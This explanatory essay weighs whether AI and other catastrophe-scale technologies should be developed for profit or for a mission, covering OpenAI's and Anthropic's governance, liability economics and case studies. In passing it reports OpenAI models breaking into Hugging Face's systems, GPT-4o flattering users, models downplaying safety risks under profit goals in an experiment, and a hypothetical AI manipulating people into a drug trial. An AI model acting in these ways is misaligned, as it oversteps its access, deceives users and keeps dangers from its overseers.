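# Should technology that could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe be developed for profit or for a mission?

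## What is the disagreement about?

A few technologies could do enormous good but could also kill or disempower a large part of humanity if something went wrong. Physicists developed one of them, nuclear technology, in the 1940s, and many researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. Private firms develop most new technology, and they do it for profit. People disagree about whether these firms should also develop technologies this dangerous, or whether the work should be left to nonprofits, scientific institutions, governments, or companies with a legal duty to a public purpose.

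The founders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, faced that choice in December 2015 and set up a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would pursue AI for the good of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders reasoned that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and that the damage it might do was as hard to picture as the benefit. They thought it would be important, when that happened, to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that an organisation free of financial obligations could do this better. Donors, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

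The nonprofit form also seems to have helped with hiring. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofits at UCLA, tells a second-hand story in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025). Greg Brockman, one of the founders, offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid. Nine accepted because they worried about where AI development was heading.

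Eleven years later, companies with investors do nearly all of this work. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87, universities produced one, and partnerships between the two produced five. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, pick the notable models by hand, so the list is not complete, and many of the 95 were well behind the best models of their time. Cost alone keeps most universities from training the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for computing power in 2026 at about $50 billion, fifty times the entire 2015 pledge.

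Much of the money now comes from the stock market. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. In November 2026 Anthropic closed an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX, which trains frontier models under the name SpaceXAI, had listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which has since restructured around a for-profit company, expects to follow in 2027. Brockman, now its president, told staff in a December 2026 memo that revenue would be the company's "most important business metric", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He also asked them to resist any pressure that gets in the way of the mission. A large part of the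 dispute is about whether people inside a company can follow both instructions at once.

### Harm on the scale of a civilisation

A civilisation-scale catastrophe would kill or disempower a large part of humanity, or permanently damage its prospects. A war between the large nuclear powers could do this through blast and radiation, and then perhaps through failed harvests if soot blocked the sunlight. So could a virus engineered to spread easily and kill most of the people it infected, if it escaped from a laboratory. With AI, the fear is that systems more capable than people will escape their developers' control, or that a small group will use them to build weapons or seize power. The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others, since states have built nuclear weapons and used them in war, while the worst AI scenarios depend on forecasts about systems that nobody has built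 yet.

AI developers say their own technology could cause a catastrophe on this scale. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* lists the company's reasons. People could misuse the models to make chemical or biological weapons. The models could take harmful actions on their own, on a large scale, as they work with less supervision. They could also improve so fast that Anthropic has no time to test them or build adequate safeguards.

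Such a warning in a prospectus is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies that go public routinely list every risk they can think of, and disclosure helps to protect them if investors later sue. Some readers, though, think that Anthropic understated the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. OpenAI's founders also voiced the worry in 2015, when they had no shares to sell and no securities filing to prepare. The claim is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of the filing process, though it could still be wrong.

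Economists call the part of this danger that falls on outsiders an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that affects people who are not party to it and is not included in its price. When a factory pollutes a river, for example, the price its customers pay does not include the harm to people downstream.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks to shareholders at length but contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. In fairness to Anthropic, securities law requires companies to disclose the risks to investors. Nonprofits can create externalities too, as when a careless university laboratory endangers its neighbours, so a change of legal form helps only if it changes how the people in charge treat that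 danger.

### Motive, form, money and control

"For-profit" and "nonprofit" name legal forms, but people in this debate often treat them as also settling what the people in charge want, where their money comes from, and who can overrule them.

A profit-maximising firm is a company whose controllers choose whatever brings its owners the highest return. A mission-driven developer is an organisation whose controllers have committed to putting a stated purpose above financial return. It can take several legal forms. A nonprofit has no owners, and although it may earn a surplus, it may not pay it to those who control the organisation, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

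| Developer | Usual motive | Legal form | Main source of money | Who can overrule the managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | Return to owners | For-profit corporation | Sales, shareholders, lenders | A board that shareholders elect |
| Public benefit corporation (Anthropic) | Returns balanced against a stated purpose | For-profit corporation with a public purpose in its charter | Sales, shareholders, lenders | A board that shareholders elect; at Anthropic, trustees choose most of it |
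| Company under a nonprofit's control (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's mission, alongside returns to investors | For-profit corporation below a nonprofit | Sales, shareholders, lenders | The nonprofit's board |
| University laboratory | Discovery, publication, reputation | Usually a nonprofit or a public body | Grants, public funds, donations, company sponsorship | The university and its funders |
| State programme | Security, national standing, public benefit | Government agency, often with private contractors | Taxes | Ministers, the legislature, ultimately voters |

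Other forms are possible. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has wished for an international effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each row also gives only the usual case. A founder who controls an ordinary company can choose caution at the owners' expense, and a university professor may want fame or a start-up. States talk about scientific and economic leadership, but the essay Keep the Future Human claims that military and intelligence leaders, in private, mostly ask how to get the most powerful AI first. The essay offers no record of such meetings, but the suspicion is reasonable, and it is enough to show that public money does not guarantee a public-spirited motive.

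An organisation's legal form only loosely constrains its motive. OpenAI describes a public benefit corporation as a company that has to advance its mission. Chan Loui describes it as a for-profit company whose directors may consider something besides shareholders' profit. Asked what a merely aspirational purpose amounts to, she answered that it is good PR. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because directors with a duty to balance profit and purpose must consider the purpose but can give it very little weight. Nonprofit directors have a stricter duty, because a state attorney general can remove them for abandoning the purpose, but only if the attorney general is willing to act.

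Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars from people who bought shares in November, but gave them almost no control over the company. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), four of the seven directors are appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that the seven founders also hold 50.1% of all votes. A columnist wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the new shareholders have no say in running the company.

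The trustees can overrule Anthropic's managers, but all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise them.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has more control than its share of the equity would suggest. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, which *Update* (2026),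 from the campaign Not For Private Gain, counts in OpenAI's favour.

Their main worry is that the nonprofit may not be watching the company closely enough. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and they find no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to oversight. They also object that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Another group of critics, in the *OpenAI Report Card*, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who are not also on the company's board. The Foundation has the legal power to dismiss the company's directors, but one can doubt that it would use this power, because nine of its eleven directors would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues.

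### Three claims inside one

Someone who holds that mission-driven actors should build dangerous technology may mean any of three things.

One claim is about incentives. On this view, a mission-driven developer has less to gain from rushing a release and less to lose from delaying it, because it has no shareholders whose shares would fall in value. If that is right, even ordinary, self-interested people would behave more carefully in such an organisation.

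Another is the claim that the people who run mission-driven organisations have better judgement or character. On this view, they are more careful, more honest or more aware of the danger, and would act well even when their incentives pointed the other way.

The remaining claim is about legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, not the ability to make them well.

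Each can be true while the others are false. A donor-funded laboratory with no shareholders or sales targets could have good financial incentives, yet be run by five enthusiasts who badly misjudge the risk and whom the public had no say in choosing. The head of an ordinary company could see the danger clearly and be willing to wait, but investors would sell and rivals would pull ahead. That person would have good character but bad incentives, and no public mandate. An elected government running a secret crash programme has the best claim to legitimacy of the three, but its leaders may be desperate to be first and may barely understand what their scientists are making.

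OpenAI's founding statement relies mostly on an argument about incentives, chiefly that the organisation would be free from financial obligations. It also relies on readers trusting the founders' judgement. It contains little about legitimacy. The founders said that humanity should benefit, but they named no public body that would help decide what counted as a benefit or how much risk was acceptable.

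They came closest to an answer when they wrote that AI should reach people as broadly and evenly as possible, which would at least spread the power. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quote that sentence with the ending "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible". One missing word doesn't support much of a conclusion, but the original qualification matters because someone has to decide how widely a dangerous technology can safely spread.

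People also talk past each other about Anthropic's share sale because some are discussing character and others incentives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Even if he is wholly sincere, Tallarita may be right to worry that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of the company's equity, so a fall in the share price would reduce their wealth too.

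It is hard to tell the two apart from past conduct. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school gives some of the credit to the agreement between the trust and the founders, but he also says the company felt it was leading the field at the time. A careful developer would have held the model back, but a less careful one might have done the same if it felt it was ahead.

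Even a perfect safety record could not settle whether the companies have the right to decide on everyone else's behalf. Gadinis also told NPR that the companies know their models better than anyone, so society has to work with them. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but it does not show that they have that right, just as a surgeon's greater knowledge does not remove the need for the patient's consent.

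Keep the Future Human rejects the choice between profit and mission. Companies see themselves as responsible stewards of AI and states see themselves as guardians against hostile powers, but the essay argues that both are mistaken because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If so, even a developer with better incentives and better people would lose control, and the choice that matters is whether anyone should build such a system. The argument depends on the premise that control is impossible. Anthropic told investors only that its safeguards might prove inadequate, which is a much weaker claim.

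## What does the profit motive do well?

The argument for leaving dangerous technology to firms starts with their record on ordinary technology. For-profit companies developed most of the medicines, aircraft, computers and phones people use today, often building on publicly funded research, and competition pushed them to make these products cheaper and more reliable. Defenders of markets attribute this to firms' incentives, which work tolerably well even when the people running the firms are selfish.

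### How firms find out what works

Prices show developers what people want. If hospitals will pay more for software that reads X-rays than schools will pay for software that marks essays, developers learn where their work is worth more and have a reason to act on it. A grant committee has to guess where the work is worth more. But prices give more weight to people with more money, which is one reason why drug companies have spent little on diseases that mainly affect the poor.

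Nobody knows in advance which approach to a new technology will succeed. In a market, many firms can try different approaches, and those that choose badly run out of money. This is hard on their staff and investors, but it frees engineers and capital for something better. Governments find it harder to end a failing programme, because the officials who started it would have to admit a mistake, and continuing doesn't cost them their own money.

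The prospect of a return also attracts far more capital than donors usually give. The donations pledged to OpenAI at its founding would pay for very little of the computing power it buys today.

Customers and insurers punish firms whose products fail, and those firms' reputations suffer. A bank will not buy an AI system that leaks its clients' records. An insurer will charge more to cover a firm whose machines injure people, or refuse to cover it. Some of this pressure also improves the kind of safety that helps prevent catastrophe, because business customers want models that follow instructions and do not delete files without permission, and researchers who worry about losing control of AI want much the same. But customers can only punish faults they notice, and they have little reason to punish faults that hurt other people.

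AI companies rely especially on the argument that early release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, makes AI safer. No developer can foresee everything that millions of people will do with a product. If a developer releases a weak version early, faults appear while the system can still do little damage, and they can be fixed before a stronger one is built. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a problem the company's own tests had missed. Early release also gives governments and the public time to adapt. Even a well-intentioned laboratory that worked in secret for ten years and then released a very powerful system would have had no such chance to learn from users.

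This works only if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. A developer would learn little about a model that can design a virus from years of harmless experience with one that cannot. The developer must also be able to undo the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once people have downloaded them.

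### How much of the benefit innovators keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in a 2004 working paper that innovators captured about 2.2% of the surplus from innovation in the United States after the Second World War. The surplus is roughly an innovation's total value to society minus the cost of producing it. The free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek, in *What a Bargain!* (2004), described this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) made estimates for major industries as well as the non-farm business economy, and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the surplus.

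If the figure is even roughly right, the public gets a very good deal from people who are trying to get rich. Rivals copy a new product, prices fall, and buyers end up with most of the gain, so in ordinary cases it hardly matters whether the inventor cared about them.

The same figure points to a weakness, because firms decide what to develop by what they can collect. Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and be worth $200 million to the world, but the firm could get only $9 million from customers. The firm will drop the project, and the world will be $190 million worse off. AI safety research can have this problem. If a company publishes a better way to test models for dangerous behaviour, every rival can use it, so the company will invest too little in such work unless it also helps sell the company's own models. Nordhaus's average does not show how often firms drop such projects,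 since it covers only innovations that somebody paid for.

Nordhaus suggested that innovators may accept such a small share partly because they are too optimistic. That optimism can be good for society when the product is ordinary, since investors bear most of the loss if it proves wrong. A founder developing a dangerous technology might be just as optimistic about its safety, but other people would bear the loss if the founder were wrong. The post-war American economy also had no civilisation-scale accident, so an average from that period does not include the cost of one.

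### The moral case for profit

Even someone who accepts that profit-seeking usually works may think it wrong to put profit first when lives are at stake. The best-known defence of putting profit first is the economist Milton Friedman's essay in the New York Times Magazine of September 1970, in which he argued that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Zingales, in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, calls the essay a crucial milestone in a debate that goes back at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the Harvard Law Review.

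Friedman argued mainly that managers work for the owners. A manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees without having been elected to do so. This is partly an argument about legitimacy, and it also counts against some mission-driven developers, whose leaders decide on their own what humanity needs.

Friedman thought managers should pursue profit only within the basic rules of society, which he found in law and "ethical custom" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2019). Those rules prohibit a good deal in an established industry. But law and custom can be years behind a new technology, and a company could then take large risks with other people's lives without breaking any settled rule.

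In *Business Ethics without Stakeholders* (2006), the philosopher Joseph Heath offers a narrower defence. He agrees that managers may work for shareholders' profit, but holds that society has a reason to allow this only because of what competition produces. He compares managers to divorce lawyers, who can seek the largest settlement for their clients and still act professionally. Under the right conditions, competition between profit-seeking firms brings about a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Those conditions are strict. Among other things, buyers must know what they are buying, no firm may have the power to set prices, and no costs may fall on outsiders.

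When a condition fails, economists call this a market failure, and Heath's rule is that firms may not exploit one, because a firm can then enrich its shareholders without making society any more efficient (Rauterberg 2016, *The Corporation’s Place in Society*). The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point in 1973 about pollution and products whose dangers the seller knows better than the buyer. He thought it wrong even to use the usual efficiency arguments for profit in such cases. Heath derives rules for managers from this principle, such as minimising harm to outsiders and competing only on price and quality. Managers must also not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections, according to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

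Heath's version holds an AI company to a much stricter standard than Friedman's. Suppose a company cuts its safety tests short to launch before a rival. This breaks no law but leaves the public with the extra risk. Friedman could object only if the company had violated some established custom. Heath would say the company had lost its justification for seeking profit, at least for that decision.

Heath doesn't blame the profit motive for every corporate scandal. He argues that managers at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, failed to make profits and then hid more than $26 billion of debt to look profitable. They were serving themselves at the shareholders' expense. Owners have a financial reason to look for that kind of deception, but a nonprofit has no owners to do so.

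In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2022) doubt that efficiency matters so much morally. They imagine a grower of red apples, Ann, who has no savings and starves when customers switch to a new blue variety. Heath's rule allows this terrible outcome because no market has failed and the result is efficient. They also argue that managers in real markets cannot know enough to act as if markets were perfect. If Heath instead required only that deals benefit both sides, they think his standard would be too weak.

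They would let firms make mutually beneficial deals but forbid discrimination and the exploitation of market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. This rule is easier to apply to a dangerous technology because a manager does not have to work out what an efficient market would have done. People will still argue over what is foreseeable, and many researchers think AI catastrophe is too speculative to count. A company that has warned its investors of catastrophic risks, as Anthropic has, would find it hard to dismiss those risks as too speculative.

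### The race for the human genome

A public scientific project and a firm both set out to sequence human DNA, which allows a fairly direct comparison between them. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to do the job in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised an earlier draft, and many observers credited Celera with this change. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued until April 2003.

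From 1996 the public project's laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but it reportedly charged drug companies between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to turn the data into a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera held these rights by contract and lost them for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too. Customers knew that all the data would be free by 2003, but they paid because they did not want to wait.

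Heidi Williams, an economist then at MIT, measured how those two years of restrictions affected later research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), she tracked 27,882 genes, 1,682 of which Celera had held under its terms for some time. For each gene, she counted papers on its links to diseases and other traits, and checked whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

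That gap might only mean that Celera held less interesting genes, since the public project had targeted genes of known medical value early, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Williams therefore followed the same genes over time, and found that scientists published more about a gene once Celera's rights over it had ended. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with the 635 that it reached in 2003. The amount published about a gene before 2001 did not predict its group, so which genes were restricted for the extra year was close to random. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but knowledge of the genes freed later stayed behind. Her data were consistent with each extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year.

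Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30% overall. Licence talks between Celera and a company with an idea for a test could fail or never start because neither side knew the other's costs and prospects well, even though a licence could in principle always have left both better off. A 2008 study by Fiona Murray and colleagues, which Williams cites, found a similar effect for genetically engineered mice. When DuPont's rights over some of these mice ended, citations to papers on them rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on other mice.

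None of this shows that the world would have been better off without Celera. Williams says she did not measure the effect of its entry into the race. If Celera sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, the gain may have outweighed the loss on 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum and released the data, which would have kept the incentive to hurry without the restrictions.

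Speed and open data were good in the genome race because a genome sequence helps doctors and was unlikely to kill anyone. With a dangerous technology, such as a system that could help someone build a biological weapon, finishing two years sooner might be harmful, and a company that restricted access might benefit the public.

### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet, showed with AlphaFold that a for-profit company can also give its results away. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had wanted a way to do this for fifty years, because a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, discusses it with his Google colleague James Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). According to the interview, AlphaFold could predict an unfamiliar protein's structure within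 seconds. Over about a year, DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute.

The profit motive deserves only part of the credit for AlphaFold. The system learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years with very expensive equipment, and no company would have paid for so much basic research that its rivals could use. Hassabis also says that he thinks of himself first and foremost as a scientist. Alphabet could afford to let him act like one because it made large profits from other products. It also had commercial reasons to do so, since the free database won DeepMind prestige and Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a for-profit company can do public-spirited science, but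 weaker evidence that investors would tolerate such generosity if the company had no other products to sell.

The case for profit depends on two conditions. First, errors have to be survivable, because a society can learn from a failure only if enough of it remains to try again. When AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure incorrectly, for example, a researcher loses some time and an experiment corrects the mistake. Second, the people who make the errors have to pay for most of the damage, because otherwise competition may reward recklessness. An AI company that sells a customer-service chatbot comes close to meeting both conditions, but one training a system that could escape its control may meet neither.

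## Why might a profit-maximising firm take too much catastrophic risk?

A company has less financial reason to prevent an accident when most of the harm would fall on outsiders and would cost far more than the company owns. Moving fast also brings in money immediately.

An invented example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion has built a powerful new system. It can launch now and earn $20 billion, with a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $10,000 billion. Or it can test the system for a year, which would cut the chance of an accident to 0.1% but lower its profit to $15 billion because rivals would take some of its customers. If the accident happens, the company earns nothing and loses all its assets to the victims.

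| Choice (billions of dollars) | Counting only what the firm can lose | Counting the whole harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | 99% × 20 − 1% × 50 = 19.3 | 99% × 20 − 1% × 10,000 = −80.2 |
| Test for a year | 99.9% × 15 − 0.1% × 50 = 14.9 | 99.9% × 15 − 0.1% × 10,000 = 5.0 |

A firm that maximises profit will launch now, because launching is worth $4.4 billion more to it than waiting. The firm takes into account that an accident would destroy everything it owns, but that loss is only 0.5% of the harm the accident would cause. Waiting would be the better choice for the firm only if it had more than about $535 billion at stake.

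The example leaves out customers' gains, which could be large, since Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2% of the surplus. If a year's delay cost customers more than about $85 billion, launching immediately would be better for the world overall, even at ten times the risk. The argument against the firm is therefore strongest when the possible harm is too large for any plausible year of benefits to outweigh.

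### More harm than the firm can pay for

Lawyers and economists call someone judgement-proof if they cannot pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million. The company may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose no more than its assets.

In Shavell's model, taking care costs x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause a loss of L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm with assets of y, smaller than L, acts roughly as if the loss were only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y. Each extra bit of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

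The firm can also take too much risk by entering the business at all. A nuclear plant might do more expected harm than good even if its operator runs it carefully, in which case nobody should have built it. Limited liability makes both problems worse, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Creditors and victims cannot take the shareholders' homes or savings.

There is good evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied United States v. Bestfoods, a Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up after insolvent subsidiaries. Courts in some parts of the country had already protected parents, so plants there served as a comparison group. Where the protection was new, subsidiaries released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also made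 15 to 17% fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution, but did not noticeably raise output. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as Shavell's theory predicts.

Texas did roughly the opposite in 2001, when it required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small drillers then did much less environmental damage and also produced less. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not large ones, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market.

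Both studies concern ordinary pollution, and an increase of 5 to 9% is far from reckless. The largest AI companies also have far more to lose than a small Texas driller. But a company can lose only what it owns, so its wealth protects the public only up to that amount, and the damage from a civilisation-scale catastrophe would exceed any company's assets.

A large company can also pass a risk to a poorer firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas companies often transfer low-revenue wells to firms with lower revenues. The wells keep producing similar amounts, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI company could similarly leave the most dangerous uses of its models to start-ups with few assets.

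An AI that killed everyone would kill the company's owners and managers too, so the worst harm would not be entirely external. This should make them more careful than the table implies. Still, a founder who accepts a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and a place in history is also accepting that chance for eight billion people who get much less in return and never agreed to it.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

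The firm in the example knows the odds, but real developers have to guess them with little evidence, because the catastrophe has never happened. If twenty companies each launched a system with an independent 1% chance of disaster, there would be an 82% chance that nothing happened. In that case, all twenty would look safe, and those that had skipped the year of testing would look better run because their profits would be higher. Insurers and investors would have no losses from which to learn about the risk.

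A manager who postpones a launch has to explain the missing revenue within months, but can never point to a catastrophe that the delay prevented. Even a manager who cares about safety may then start to read unclear evidence as a sign that the launch is safe.

An experiment with language models offers some indirect evidence of this. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) asked eight models from different companies to review safety reports for a fictional maker of cleaning products. One report showed workplace injuries rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Another showed a cluster of near misses on a single shift. The third concerned a bathroom cleaner whose eye-irritation score was on the border between two hazard classes. In each report, one of the company's experts offered a reassuring explanation.

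So gave every model three versions of the instructions. The first contained only the model's role and the company's policies. The second added a paragraph that made maximising profitability the primary objective, but warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. The third kept the profit goal and warning, and described the consequences of each kind of mistake. Each model reviewed each report 50 times under each version, for 3,600 trials in all, and three language models scored the answers.

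The profit paragraph made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassuring explanation without raising the issue. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, or to 66.0% under the version that described the costs. Nearly all the models noticed the risk in every condition, but with the profit goal they more often gave a financial reason to dismiss it, less often argued that investigating early would save money, and rated the same facts as less severe.

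The effect varied widely between models. It was above 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. By late 2026 much stronger models, which may behave differently, had replaced most of these. Each trial involved only one document, and the models raised obvious dangers whatever their instructions.

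Other goals had this effect too. In a follow-up with four models and simpler instructions, a profit goal raised permissive answers by 8.3 points, while goals of growth and efficiency each raised them by 9.7. A goal that mentioned stakeholders and a goal of profit plus safety each raised them by 6.4 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only a pure safety goal made almost no difference. A nonprofit that tells its staff, or its AI systems, to grow quickly for the good of humanity could therefore have the same problem. The experiment is weak evidence of how human managers behave, but it is directly relevant to companies that use models to decide which warnings reach the board.

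### Letting the law set the price

Defenders of profit can accept most of this and still want firms to maximise profit. They think the firm in the example is responding sensibly to bad rules, and that lawmakers should change them so that dangerous choices cost firms more. Friedman himself expected managers to stay within the law.

Liability for accidents is one way to do this. Ordinary negligence law makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this is too weak for AI. He points out that a court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. In the same way, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing if its model then caused harm, even if its engineers knew the tests were inadequate.

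Weil prefers strict liability, which already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. They must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Under this rule, an AI company would have a reason to ask whether the standard precautions are good enough, and to wait if they are not. It could also use knowledge that no regulator has.

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of the judgement-proof firm, though. The firm in the table already expects to lose everything it owns after an accident, and it still launches. Shavell finds that a negligence rule can give such firms a stronger incentive to be careful, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability completely. But he assumes that care takes effort, not money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that his result depends heavily on this assumption. Safety testing at an AI company is expensive,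 so the result may not apply there.

Compulsory insurance could help, since it makes the firm pay in advance for harm it could not pay for afterwards. A fair premium equals the chance of an accident times the harm. The firm in the example would pay $100 billion to launch now but only $10 billion to launch after a year of testing, so it would test. In Texas, insurers could charge a driller more if it had a bad safety record.

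Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and someone can pay the claim. Shavell shows that if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because the firm no longer has its own assets at risk. He imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy, and so stops paying for extra inspections and better training. The amount of cover available is also limited. American insurers will sell at most $500 million per site to cover public damage from a nuclear plant, and the accident in the example is 20,000 times as large.

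A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets. In AI, they would also favour the richest companies.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way to deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. If a court can't collect damages after a catastrophe, it would collect them earlier, from companies responsible for near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. A more capable system with the same fault might have waited and done something far worse, so the court would make the company pay for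 the injuries and add punitive damages for the larger risk it took. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil says they would have to award them even when the company's conduct was neither.

This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable one, but with ten, only ten times as large. In the example, where a court could collect at most $50 billion at a time, there would have to be at least 200 near misses for each catastrophe. A judge would also have to estimate how much harm the catastrophe would have done if it had happened.

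Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, they could train a model out of small deceptions but leave it capable of a large one. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would make damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. That is sensible, but to judge that connection, a court would need to understand the model's inner workings better than researchers do now.

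Licensing doesn't depend on a firm's ability to pay damages. The state forbids the activity until a developer has met certain conditions, such as the year of testing in the example, so even a penniless firm would have to wait. But the regulator has to know which conditions to set. Shavell adds that a firm that has met them pays nothing for the remaining danger. After testing, the expected harm in the example is still $10 billion, so a licensed firm that expected to earn only $8 billion would go ahead even though the world would be worse off.

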